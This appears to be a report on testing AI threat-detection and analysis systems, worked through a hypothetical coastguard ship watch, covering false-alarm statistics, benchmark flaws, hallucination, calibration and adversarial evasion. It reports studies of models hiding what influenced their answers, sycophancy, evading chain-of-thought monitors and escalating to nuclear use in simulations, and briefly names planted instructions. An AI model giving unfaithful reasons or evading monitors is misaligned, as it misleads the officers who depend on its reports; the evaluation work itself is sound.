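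A high area under the ROC curve can hide a large number of false alarms. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 50 per cent. If a detector scores every threat above exactly 99 per cent of harmless tracks, its area is 99 per cent. But the other 1 per cent, about 1,000 tracks, score higher than any threat, so an officer working down the list would read all of them before reaching a smuggler. TimeRadar showed the same effect in real test data on network intrusions, where it ranked attacks well but had a precision below 1 per cent.

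A precision–recall curve is more useful because it plots precision against the detection rate (recall). The area under it is roughly the average precision over all detection rates, and random guessing would score about the base rate. But precision depends on the mix of cases in the test. If the coastguard tested the supplier's detector on 500 threats and 500 harmless tracks, it would get 450 real alarms and 5 false ones, a precision of 99 per cent. At sea, where threats are much rarer, the same detector would have a precision of 0.9 per cent. An official should ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the system will use, then calculate precision using the agency's own base rate.

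### How much test data the claim needs

Suppose the coastguard runs the system on 33,000 harmless tracks and it raises no false alarms. If the true rate were 9 in 100,000, the system would raise about three on average, and the chance of it raising none would be about 5 per cent. The coastguard can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than 9 in 100,000.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The chance of no false alarms in n independent tracks is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nF) when F is small. The chance falls to 5 per cent when nF is about 3, so the upper limit on F is about 3/n.

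A test of 33,000 tracks is the minimum, and a good system could easily fail it. A system with a true rate of 3 in 100,000, a third of the permitted rate, would on average raise one false alarm in the test and would have only a 37 per cent chance of raising none. To make the same claim while allowing one false alarm, the coastguard needs about 53,000 tracks, and to allow two it needs about 70,000. It should fix the number of tracks in advance, because a tester who keeps adding tracks until the result looks good enough will eventually pass some systems that should fail.

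Evidence about the detection rate is scarcer. If the coastguard has 30 confirmed threats and the system flags them all, the one-sided 95 per cent lower limit on the detection rate is 0.05^(1/30), or about 90 per cent, and a two-sided interval starts at 88 per cent. If the system misses three, it scores 90 per cent, but the exact two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 73 to 98 per cent. The ship watch would miss nearly three threats a day at a detection rate of 73 per cent, and about one every five days at 98 per cent. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side of 90 per cent would take nearly 400 confirmed threats.

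This uncertainty hardly affects precision. At a false-alarm rate of 9 in 100,000, precision would be between 45 and 52 per cent across the whole interval. A coastguard could therefore know fairly well what share of its alarms were real while having little idea how many smugglers it was missing.

### Many tracks of one ship

All these calculations assume that cases are independent, meaning that the result for one doesn't help predict the result for another. Tracks of the same ship are not independent. A ferry that crosses the same strait every day produces 365 similar tracks a year, and a detector that treats one as normal will probably treat the rest as normal too.

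The coastguard collects 33,000 tracks in about eight hours, but 33,000 tracks collected over a few weeks might come from only 1,500 ships. In the worst case, the detector treats all tracks from the same ship alike, so the coastguard has only 1,500 independent observations. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3/1,500, or 0.2 per cent, which would allow 200 false alarms a day. The true limit lies between this and the limit for 33,000 independent tracks, depending on how alike a ship's tracks are. Weather has a similar effect, since a test that covers one calm week provides only one observation of the weather, however many ships sailed in it.

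In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published guidance on a closely related problem. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that the test could have included. The difference matters when an agency compares suppliers. According to NIST's summary of the guidance, *New Report*, two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. In the ship watch, the score of 27 out of 30 describes only the 30 smugglers in the test, so the coastguard uses the interval of 73 to 98 per cent as its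 estimate for other smugglers like them.

Keller and colleagues used generalised linear mixed models to analyse results from 22 leading language models. This form of regression separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question, which an average score can hide. For example, a group of models averaged about 83 per cent both on questions about tables of data and on questions about logical fallacies. On the tables, they answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question.

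A detection rate of 90 per cent could arise in the same two ways. The detector might flag nine smugglers in ten on every voyage and never flag the tenth, who could carry on for years. Or it might flag each smuggler on nine voyages in ten, in which case a regular smuggler would soon trigger an alarm. To tell these apart, the coastguard needs data on several voyages by each known smuggler and a record of which ship made each one.

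The regression gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but it relies on more assumptions. It is also least useful when a test produces no false alarms, which is when the ship watch needs it most. The results then don't show how strongly false alarms cluster by ship, so the cautious choice is to count ships.

NIST is also working on how to design tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes draft guidance for automated tests of language models, which covers defining the objective, choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft, which gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations. Public comments on it are due by 6 October 2026.

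### Uncertain labels and missing threats

The coastguard would probably take its harmless tracks from ordinary traffic in which nobody reported a problem. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about three of every 33,000 such tracks would belong to real threats. A perfect detector would flag those three, and the testers would wrongly count them as false alarms. The measured false alarm rate would be 9 in 100,000, the most the system is allowed, even though the true rate was zero.

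The testers should therefore investigate every alarm before they count it as false. This is practical because there will be few alarms. Some investigations will reach no conclusion, so the testers should report two false-alarm rates, one that counts the unresolved cases as harmless and one that counts them as threats.

Labels are unreliable even in public test data. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) describes how the curators of TSB-AD, a large benchmark for time-series detectors, removed series that had labelling errors or too little context for anyone to detect the anomalies. An agency has to screen its own records for the same problems.

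Unnoticed threats are a more serious problem, because they never enter the set of confirmed threats. Suppose patrols caught 30 smugglers and the system flags 27 of them. Another 30 may have got away, perhaps by behaving more like ordinary traffic, and the system might flag only 9 of those. Its true detection rate would then be 36 out of 60, or 60 per cent, which is outside the interval of 73 to 98 per cent calculated from the smugglers who were caught. The bias is worse still if patrols used an older detector to choose which ships to board, since a new detector can then score well by flagging the same ships.

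In principle, the coastguard could correct for this by boarding a random sample of ships that the system did not flag. But if the system misses one threat a day, only about one unflagged track in 99,000 is a threat, and 1,000 random boardings would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Threats discovered in other ways are a more practical source of evidence. For example, customs officers may find drugs in a warehouse and trace them to a ship, or a crew member may talk. The coastguard should keep these cases in a separate set, because they were discovered without using the ship's track.

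### Test data that the model has already seen

A foundation model may have trained on the data that an agency uses to test it, a problem known as contamination. A language model that has read a published dataset and its answers can score well by repeating them. Contamination could instead lower a forecasting detector's score, because a model that has memorised a series, including its anomaly, may predict the anomaly correctly and so fail to flag it.

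This worry predates foundation models. In 1999, Axelsson discussed a large evaluation of intrusion detectors that seemed to show low false-alarm rates. He pointed out that the developers had received training data very similar to the test data, so the evaluation had not really tested how well their systems suppressed false alarms.

A coastguard can cheaply avoid testing a model on data it was trained on by using tracks recorded after the supplier finished training it. The coastguard should also keep some of those tracks in reserve. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the coastguard has to send its test tracks there, and a later version might be trained on them unless the contract forbids it and the supplier complies.

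NIST now tests models on data that it keeps from developers, through a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations with data can propose a task, developers can submit models, and NIST will publish each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary. NIST plans to expand the programme over four phases to hundreds of tasks and datasets, including operational data that is sensitive but unclassified. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* schedule put the start of testing in August 2026.

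NIST's *AITE Overview* lists only three tests so far, on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), checking variants in the human genome and recognising public-safety events in images. The public-safety test is the closest to security work. It has 3,000 trials and scores models with a detection cost function, usually a weighted sum of misses and false alarms like the one in the bombs-and-cigarettes comparison. Even if all 3,000 trials were harmless and independent and a model raised no false alarms, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on its false-alarm rate, which is eleven times too high for the ship watch.

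NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar results on new data from results on the present tasks. The programme is therefore more useful to the coastguard as an example of how to run a test than as a source of scores.

### Scoring rules that flatter a detector

For years, researchers tested time-series detectors using a rule called point adjustment, which credits a detector with every reading in an anomaly if it flags any of them. The rule is reasonable enough, because an officer needs only one timely alarm when a tanker leaves its route, not one every minute.

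But point adjustment makes long anomalies very easy to find, even by random guessing. A week of readings taken once a minute contains about 10,000 values. Suppose the tanker is off its route for 500 of them and a program flags one reading in every hundred at random. It will flag about 5 readings during the anomaly and 95 outside it. Its precision is 5 per cent, its detection rate 1 per cent and its F1 below 0.02. Point adjustment counts all 500 readings in the anomaly as detected, which raises precision to 84 per cent, the detection rate to 100 per cent and F1 to 0.91.

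*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) set out this objection and showed, in theory and by experiment, that random scores could match the best published methods under point adjustment. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raised an ordinary detector's F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to its alarms. An agency can keep the sensible part of the rule by counting each anomaly once, provided that it also groups false alarms into events and limits how late an alarm can come.

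Liu and Paparrizos introduced the TSB-AD benchmark in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) in response to flawed datasets, biased measures and inconsistent testing. It contains 1,070 series from 40 datasets, and its recommended measure is VUS-PR. It also has separate lists of series for tuning and evaluating detectors, as *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes. Many studies lack that separation. Uray and colleagues, for example, chose their threshold on the test data, which an agency can't do with threats it hasn't seen yet.

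In the single-author preprint *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random scores could still pass for skill under the newer measures. For each of 250 series, Lyu took the best result from six real detectors, such as PCA and an isolation forest, and counted how often random scores reached at least 90 per cent of it. With one random attempt per series, they seldom did. Lyu then kept only the best of several random attempts, as a researcher might run a model repeatedly and publish the best run.

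| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1, which rewards alarms close to an anomaly | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, based on ROC curves | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, based on precision–recall curves | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The measures based on ROC curves are vulnerable to chance because each series contains only one anomaly. Random scores will sometimes be high at that anomaly, so the area under the curve varies widely around 50 per cent, and the best of many attempts can look excellent. In a typical series here, only about 0.3 per cent of readings are anomalous, so almost any random alarm is false and precision can't vary in the same way. This is some reassurance about the VUS-PR scores that Lan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues reported for foundation models.

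Repeated attempts can also make the coastguard's own test misleading. A detector with a true detection rate of 80 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of flagging at least 27 out of 30 threats. If a supplier tries ten such detectors and their results are independent, there is about a 73 per cent chance that at least one will reach 27. The coastguard should ask how many versions the supplier tried, then test the chosen one again on threats that were not used to choose it.

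### Synthetic ship anomalies

Since confirmed threats are so scarce, researchers often make their own anomalies, as Park and colleagues did for AIS-LLM. The most careful recent attempt for ships is a benchmark from June 2026. Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies*, started with real tracks of cargo ships and tankers off the west coast of Australia and used equations to add three types of anomaly:

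- In a position jump, the reported position moves sideways while speed and course stay the same. The jump is at least three times the track's average sideways wobble.
- In a route deviation, changes in speed and course build up over several readings, and then the ship returns to its original route.
- In a close approach, an invented second ship passes within 0.1 to 0.3 nautical miles of the real one.

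A small language model, Qwen3-8B, rated how plausible an anomaly would be at each moment. Those ratings determined where the program put the anomalies and how severe it made them, while the equations set the values and labels. Hwang and colleagues then tested 16 conventional detectors, none of them a pre-trained foundation model, and scored every reading without point adjustment. The table shows the best result for each type when 5 per cent of the 12-reading track segments contained an anomaly.

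| Anomaly | Best detector | Area under ROC curve (%) | Area under precision–recall curve (%) | Precision–recall area from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position jump | Informer | 54.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Route deviation | Vanilla Transformer | 94.4 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Close approach | Anomaly Transformer | 75.4 | 7.9 | 2.3 |

No detector was much better than guessing at finding position jumps. For route deviations, the area under the ROC curve was 94 per cent, but average precision, which the curve does not show, was only 29 per cent. When Hwang and colleagues reduced the share of segments with an anomaly from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the same detector's precision–recall area fell to 5.5 per cent. Roughly 1 reading in 200 was anomalous at that setting, whereas 1 track in 10,000 is a threat in the ship watch.

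The benchmark also gives evidence that rarity is a poor sign of danger. Hwang and colleagues found that the statistically rarest half of all readings contained only 44 per cent of the position jumps, fewer than a random half would be expected to contain. In a separate experiment with detectors trained on labelled anomalies, one detector's F1 score for close approaches rose from 16 to 42 out of 100 when it received the differences between the two ships' movements instead of a single track. That result comes from one run, but it suggests that a coastguard worried about ships meeting at sea needs a detector that compares pairs of ships.

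Synthetic cases are good for comparing detectors, because every detector is tested on the same anomalies and the tester knows where they are. They can also show which kinds of behaviour a detector can't find. If a system misses obvious position jumps, the coastguard should know that before it signs a contract. Because a program can make thousands of cases, a tester can also vary the size of a deviation to find the smallest one the system detects.

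As with AIS-LLM, good results on these synthetic anomalies don't show how many real threats a system would catch, and adding more of them doesn't change that. Ten thousand synthetic route deviations would give a very narrow interval, but only for the detection rate on deviations generated by that program. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their three types cover only part of what happens at sea. They treat position jumps as sensor faults, but someone deliberately faking a ship's position could easily fake a matching speed and course. They also left out fishing and passenger vessels because their movements are too irregular for the method, although a smuggler may well prefer a fishing boat for that reason.

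Knowing the equations can also inflate a score. A detector that measured each track's sideways wobble and flagged any wobble three times larger than average would probably find many of the position jumps that defeated all 16 detectors, because its designer would have copied the rule that created them. A supplier who knows how a coastguard makes its synthetic cases could do the same, so the coastguard should keep its method secret and change it between tests.

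Synthetic anomalies don't help measure false alarms, which depend on harmless traffic. To measure false alarms, the coastguard needs real tracks from its own waters, including those of fishing boats. It could get somewhat better evidence about detection by sending its own crews out to behave like smugglers, because their signals would pass through real transponders and receivers in real weather. But 30 such voyages would give the same wide interval as any other 30 cases, and the crews would still be behaving as the coastguard thinks smugglers behave.

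## Can the model's threat judgements and stated confidence be relied on?

An agency can rely on a model's threat judgements only as far as it has checked them against cases where the truth later became known. The best AI systems now forecast public events, such as elections and oil prices, about as well as the best human forecasters. This is good evidence that a language model can weigh information and estimate a sensible probability, but much weaker evidence that its estimates will be accurate for smugglers, who hide what they are doing. The reasons a model gives for an estimate deserve even less trust, because they often leave out what produced it.

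### From flag to judgement

In the hypothetical ship watch, the time-series model flags the tanker whose transponder stopped transmitting for eighteen hours. The language model then gathers context, forms hypotheses, weighs the evidence for each, states a probability and writes its reasons, and each step has its own typical errors.

While gathering context, the model may retrieve the record of another ship with the same name, or invent an owner that the registry doesn't list. It may also leave out the one document that explains the gap, such as a repair order for the transponder. An officer can catch an invented owner by searching the registry, but nothing in the model's text would show that a repair order was left out.

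The model then needs to consider several hypotheses, including piracy, a broken transponder and a missed satellite pass. If the officer's request already mentions smuggling, the model may consider little else. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five AI assistants tested. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a related fault in newer systems. Forecasting researchers told its author that an AI asked to assume fast AI progress just raises its estimates on every AI-related question, without working out what the assumption implies.

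A model can greatly overstate the probability of a threat if it counts the same evidence twice or ignores how rare threats are. Suppose 1 in 100 flagged tankers is smuggling, and a radar image of a second ship alongside is 50 times more likely if the tanker is smuggling than if it isn't. The image raises the odds of smuggling from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of 34 per cent. If two reports describe that same image and the model treats them as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 50 twice and gets 96 per cent. If it counts the image once but starts from even odds instead of 1:99, it gets 98 per cent.

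The probability can also depend on the wording of the question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the answers more than the models' built-in randomness did. The models they tested are old now, but the coastguard can easily check its own model by asking how likely the tanker is to be a threat and, in a separate session, how likely it is to be harmless. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent.

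Current systems still make some of these errors. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, rates AI agents as close to skilled people at forecasting. It also reports that the agents sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

### Invented facts

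In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier, several of them small, for how often they hallucinate, or invent facts. The rates ranged from 27 to 85 per cent for brief factual questions and reached 94 per cent for questions about things that don't exist. The highest rates came from two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B on the brief questions and Mistral-7B on the others. War on the Rocks wrongly presents these figures as rates for frontier models.

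The lower figure, 27 per cent, is misleading in a different way, because it counts errors only among the questions a model attempted. Bang and colleagues asked 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, with no documents to consult. Llama-3.1-405B had the 27 per cent error rate, but it declined 57 per cent of the questions, so it answered only 12 per cent of the full set wrongly. GPT-4o declined 4 per cent, and got 53 per cent of the full set right and 43 per cent wrong. The 13 models answered between 8 and 75 per cent of all questions wrongly.

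An agency has to decide which of these behaviours it prefers. In the ship watch, an officer has to search a registry if the model leaves "owner" blank, but a wrong name may send a patrol after the wrong ship or lead officers to clear the ship they should stop. A model that declines more often therefore suits this task better, even though it gives fewer correct answers. The test on made-up names also applies here, because a smuggler's shell company may have no public record, and the right answer is then that no record exists. GPT-4o accepted 42 per cent of the names in that test as real, and Llama-3.1-405B accepted 7 per cent.

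The ship watch mostly needs a model to report correctly on documents in front of it, which is an easier task. Bang and colleagues quote an error rate of 1.5 per cent for GPT-4o in December 2024 on a test of news summaries run by the company Vectara. When Vectara moved to longer and harder documents in November 2025, several leading models, including GPT-5, exceeded 10 per cent. Models also do worse when the documents contradict one another or don't contain the answer, and a file on a suspect ship is likely to have both faults. An agency should therefore test separately whether a model invents facts when it answers from memory and when it answers from documents. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does this by combining the HalluLens tasks with RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported words in answers based on retrieved documents.

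A model can be wrong without hallucinating. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as a conflict with the training data or the input, so a model isn't hallucinating if it names a tanker's previous owner because the tanker was sold after the model's training ended. A hallucination rate also doesn't measure omissions. Testers can look for those by planting a decisive document, such as the repair order, in a file and checking whether the assessment uses it.

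### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated if the events to which it gives 80 per cent happen about 80 per cent of the time. The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80 per cent in 100 cases and the event occurs in 50 of them. Each of those 50 cases adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, each of the others adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, and the average is 0.34. Someone who knew nothing about the cases and answered 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the square of 0.3, the gap between the model's stated probability and how often the event occurred.

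Calibration alone isn't enough. The constant forecast of 50 per cent was perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone choose a ship to board. A better model might give 90 per cent to half of the cases and 10 per cent to the rest, with 45 events in the first half and 5 in the second. It would be equally well calibrated, but would score 0.09 because it also separates the likely events from the unlikely ones.

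When threats are rare, a model can get a good Brier score by dismissing everything. In the ship watch, a model that gave all 100,000 tracks a probability of zero would score 0.0001. The supplier's detector from the earlier example, with its 1,000 false alarms and one missed threat, would score 0.01 if it treated each flag as a certainty, which is a hundred times worse even though it finds nine smugglers a day. Rescaling the score doesn't help. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, reports a Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that constant coin-flip odds earn 50 per cent on this index and perfect foresight earns 100. A model that dismissed every ship would come close to 100. The coastguard should instead score the language model only on flagged ships, and compare it with a constant forecast equal to the share of flagged ships that are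 threats.

Developers can correct miscalibration afterwards, usually with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to a model's past forecasts and their outcomes and uses it to adjust new forecasts. If events that the model rated 80 per cent likely have happened half the time, its next forecast of 80 per cent is changed to 50. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that this improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a small gain. The adjustment doesn't change how the model ranks ships, so it can't make up for a document that the model overlooked.

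Fitting the curve requires known outcomes, and an agency may have very few. If the model gave each of 30 ships an 80 per cent chance of being a threat and was perfectly calibrated, anything from about 20 to 28 real threats would be unsurprising. Thirty ships are therefore enough to reveal overconfidence in the model that is right half the time, but not in one that is right 70 per cent of the time.

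### What "likely" means

Most readers of an assessment see words instead of numbers. US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), which gives each likelihood term a probability range.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
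| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from analysts' confidence in their judgement, which depends on the evidence, and forbids them to state both in the same sentence. Analysts could write that the tanker likely took on oil at sea, then add in a second sentence that their confidence is low because the judgement rests on one blurred radar image. This practice grew out of failures such as the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate was among those that used confidence language without explaining it, and Congress then required agencies to evaluate how well their products express uncertainty.

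A model won't necessarily use the words this way. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using terms such as "likely". Seven gave roughly human answers, but the models' numbers shifted much more than people's did depending on whether the statement was true, so the models were mixing their own beliefs with the speaker's. The text that models learn from may not follow the scale either. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework.

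The simplest remedy is to have the model state a number and let ordinary software convert it to a word. That keeps the vocabulary consistent but doesn't make the number right. For the ship watch, the number should also stay visible, because the table's lowest term starts at 1 per cent. At the supplier's false-alarm rate, a typical flagged ship has a 0.9 per cent chance of being a threat, which is too low for any term but may still justify a check.

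### Forecasting results

Live forecasting contests provide the best evidence in the models' favour, because nobody knows the answers when forecasts are submitted. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. However, the forecasts extend only four months ahead, and the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

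Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The latest gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but the p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the professionals could still be moderately better. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so the result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen.

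In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute cautioned that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and was extrapolating from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and that many of the questions can be answered with little more than a database. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection about how the superforecasters worked is fair.

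The most important objection for security work is that a system can match the best human forecasters on ForecastBench partly by staying close to a price that many other people have set, and no market sets a price on whether a particular tanker is smuggling. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the test supplies the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests, and neither had the superforecasters' median.

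The contest winners also supplement a language model by searching the web repeatedly, combining several models and adjusting the final forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live trial in which removing search made one system's Brier score 3.6 times worse. A model on a classified network may have no web search, and its results there could be much poorer than its public results.

The officer's question is usually also conditional, such as what this ship will do if no patrol goes out. Astral Codex Ten reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the post. The researchers interviewed for the post believed AIs were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

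### Crisis simulations

Good forecasting doesn't guarantee good recommendations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented countries through a series of simulated days. All five models they tested, which are now obsolete, escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

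*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows that later models also tend to escalate. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. No model chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline.

There were only 21 games, and the instructions cast the model as a national leader in a nuclear crisis, so they don't show that a model would overrate the threat from a silent tanker. The deadline result matters most for an agency because it suggests that changing the framing can change the recommendation. The coastguard can test for this by giving the model the same ship file with and without a note that the officer has ten minutes to decide. The model should give the same probability that the ship is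 a threat both times.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested this by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". The models began to choose "A" on new questions, even when it was wrong. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The explanations almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer.

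Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 model 39 per cent. In the ship watch, a remark in an old report that a captain is "known to us" could similarly change the model's assessment without being mentioned in it.

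However, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. A judgement that takes many steps may therefore leave a more accurate record of the model's reasoning than a quick one. But the officer seldom reads that record. Suppliers often show only a summary of the reasoning, and the assessment is a separate text that the model writes for the officer.

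An agency can test the model's explanation by changing the evidence and running the model again. Suppose the assessment gives the tanker 34 per cent and cites the radar image as the main reason. If the testers remove the image, the probability should fall steeply. If it drops only to 33, the image wasn't the main reason. They then restore the image and change something the assessment doesn't mention, such as the crew's nationality. If the probability falls to 12, they have found a reason that the model didn't state, and possibly an unlawful one. Because answers vary by chance, the testers need to run each version many times.

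The model's explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. ICD 203 requires analysts to separate information from assumptions, assess alternative hypotheses and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. An officer can check a model's draft against the same rules, whether or not the draft describes how the model reached its number.

### Scoring judgements about rare, secret and prevented events

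Threat judgements can be harder to check than forecasts of events such as interest rate decisions, whose outcomes soon become public. A coastguard may never learn whether a particular tanker was smuggling. If it boards only the ships that the model scored highly, it learns how often the high scores were right but almost nothing about the accuracy of the low ones.

Prevention makes the model's record even harder to interpret. Suppose the model gives a ship a 70 per cent chance of landing drugs, but a patrol boat appears and the ship turns back without landing any. Scored as a plain forecast, the warning has a Brier score (squared error) of 0.49, while a forecast of no chance would have scored a perfect zero. But the model was judging what would happen without a patrol, which can no longer be observed. Testers should set such cases aside rather than count them as false alarms.

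Agencies can instead ask the model questions whose answers they will soon learn. For each flagged ship, the model could estimate the chance that it will enter a certain port within ten days or that the next satellite pass will show a second ship alongside. The coastguard would have hundreds of outcomes within weeks, enough to measure calibration. If the model fails this test, agencies have no reason to trust it on harder questions. Passing would show that it understands where ships go, which is only part of knowing why they go there. Agencies can't test forecasts of long-range threats this way because the outcomes are too distant. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that FutureSearch's system gave a 7 per cent chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and nobody can score that forecast for another 14 years.

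Old cases with known outcomes are another substitute, provided that the model hasn't seen the outcomes. Telling it to disregard an outcome it has seen doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a measured gap of 52 per cent in Brier scores when models were told to do this. As with the test tracks, the cases must be newer than the model's training data, and each file must contain only what officers had at the time. A customs report added a month later would reveal the outcome. Closed investigations that never became public are especially useful, because a commercial model is unlikely to have trained on them.

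When no outcome will ever show whether a threat judgement was right, experts can grade its quality instead. US agencies already regularly review their analytic products against the standards in ICD 203. The same reviewers could grade a model's drafts on whether the sources support each claim, whether the draft considers innocent explanations and whether the stated probability fits the evidence. They should grade human and machine drafts together without knowing which is which. Two reviewers should grade each draft independently, since wide disagreement would make the grades useless as a test. Good grades would show that the drafts meet the profession's standards of reasoning, but the judgements could still be wrong. Experienced analysts can share an error, as they did in the 2002 estimate on Iraq, and reviewers who share the model's error will give its drafts high marks.

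## How could an adversary make the system miss or misread a threat?

The people a security system monitors can change the data it receives. A smuggler chooses his route, fills in his ship's papers and notices when a patrol boat arrives. A detector's accuracy on past cases therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy against people trying to evade it.

Let D be the detection rate against smugglers who behave as they did in the test data, E the rate against those who have adapted, and a the share who have adapted:

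detection rate = (1 − a)D + aE

Suppose the hypothetical ship watch catches 90 per cent of smugglers who have not adapted to it (D) and 20 per cent of those who have (E). If half the smugglers adapt, the overall detection rate falls to 55 per cent. The test on 30 confirmed threats gave an interval of 73 to 98 per cent, and the true rate drops below that interval once about a quarter of smugglers have adapted. Testing on more old cases would give a more precise estimate of D but would not help estimate E or the share of smugglers who adapt (a).

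An adversary can disguise their behaviour, plant instructions in text the system reads, tamper with training data, or compromise a company that supplies part of the system.

### Changing behaviour or signals to look normal

Evasion means changing behaviour or input so that a trained model misjudges it, which requires no access to the system. A smuggler with only a ship and a transponder can keep to a ferry lane, turn a degree or two at a time, or broadcast a false position. Some detectors fail on such tracks even when nobody is trying to defeat them. The 16 that Hwang and colleagues tested failed on position jumps.

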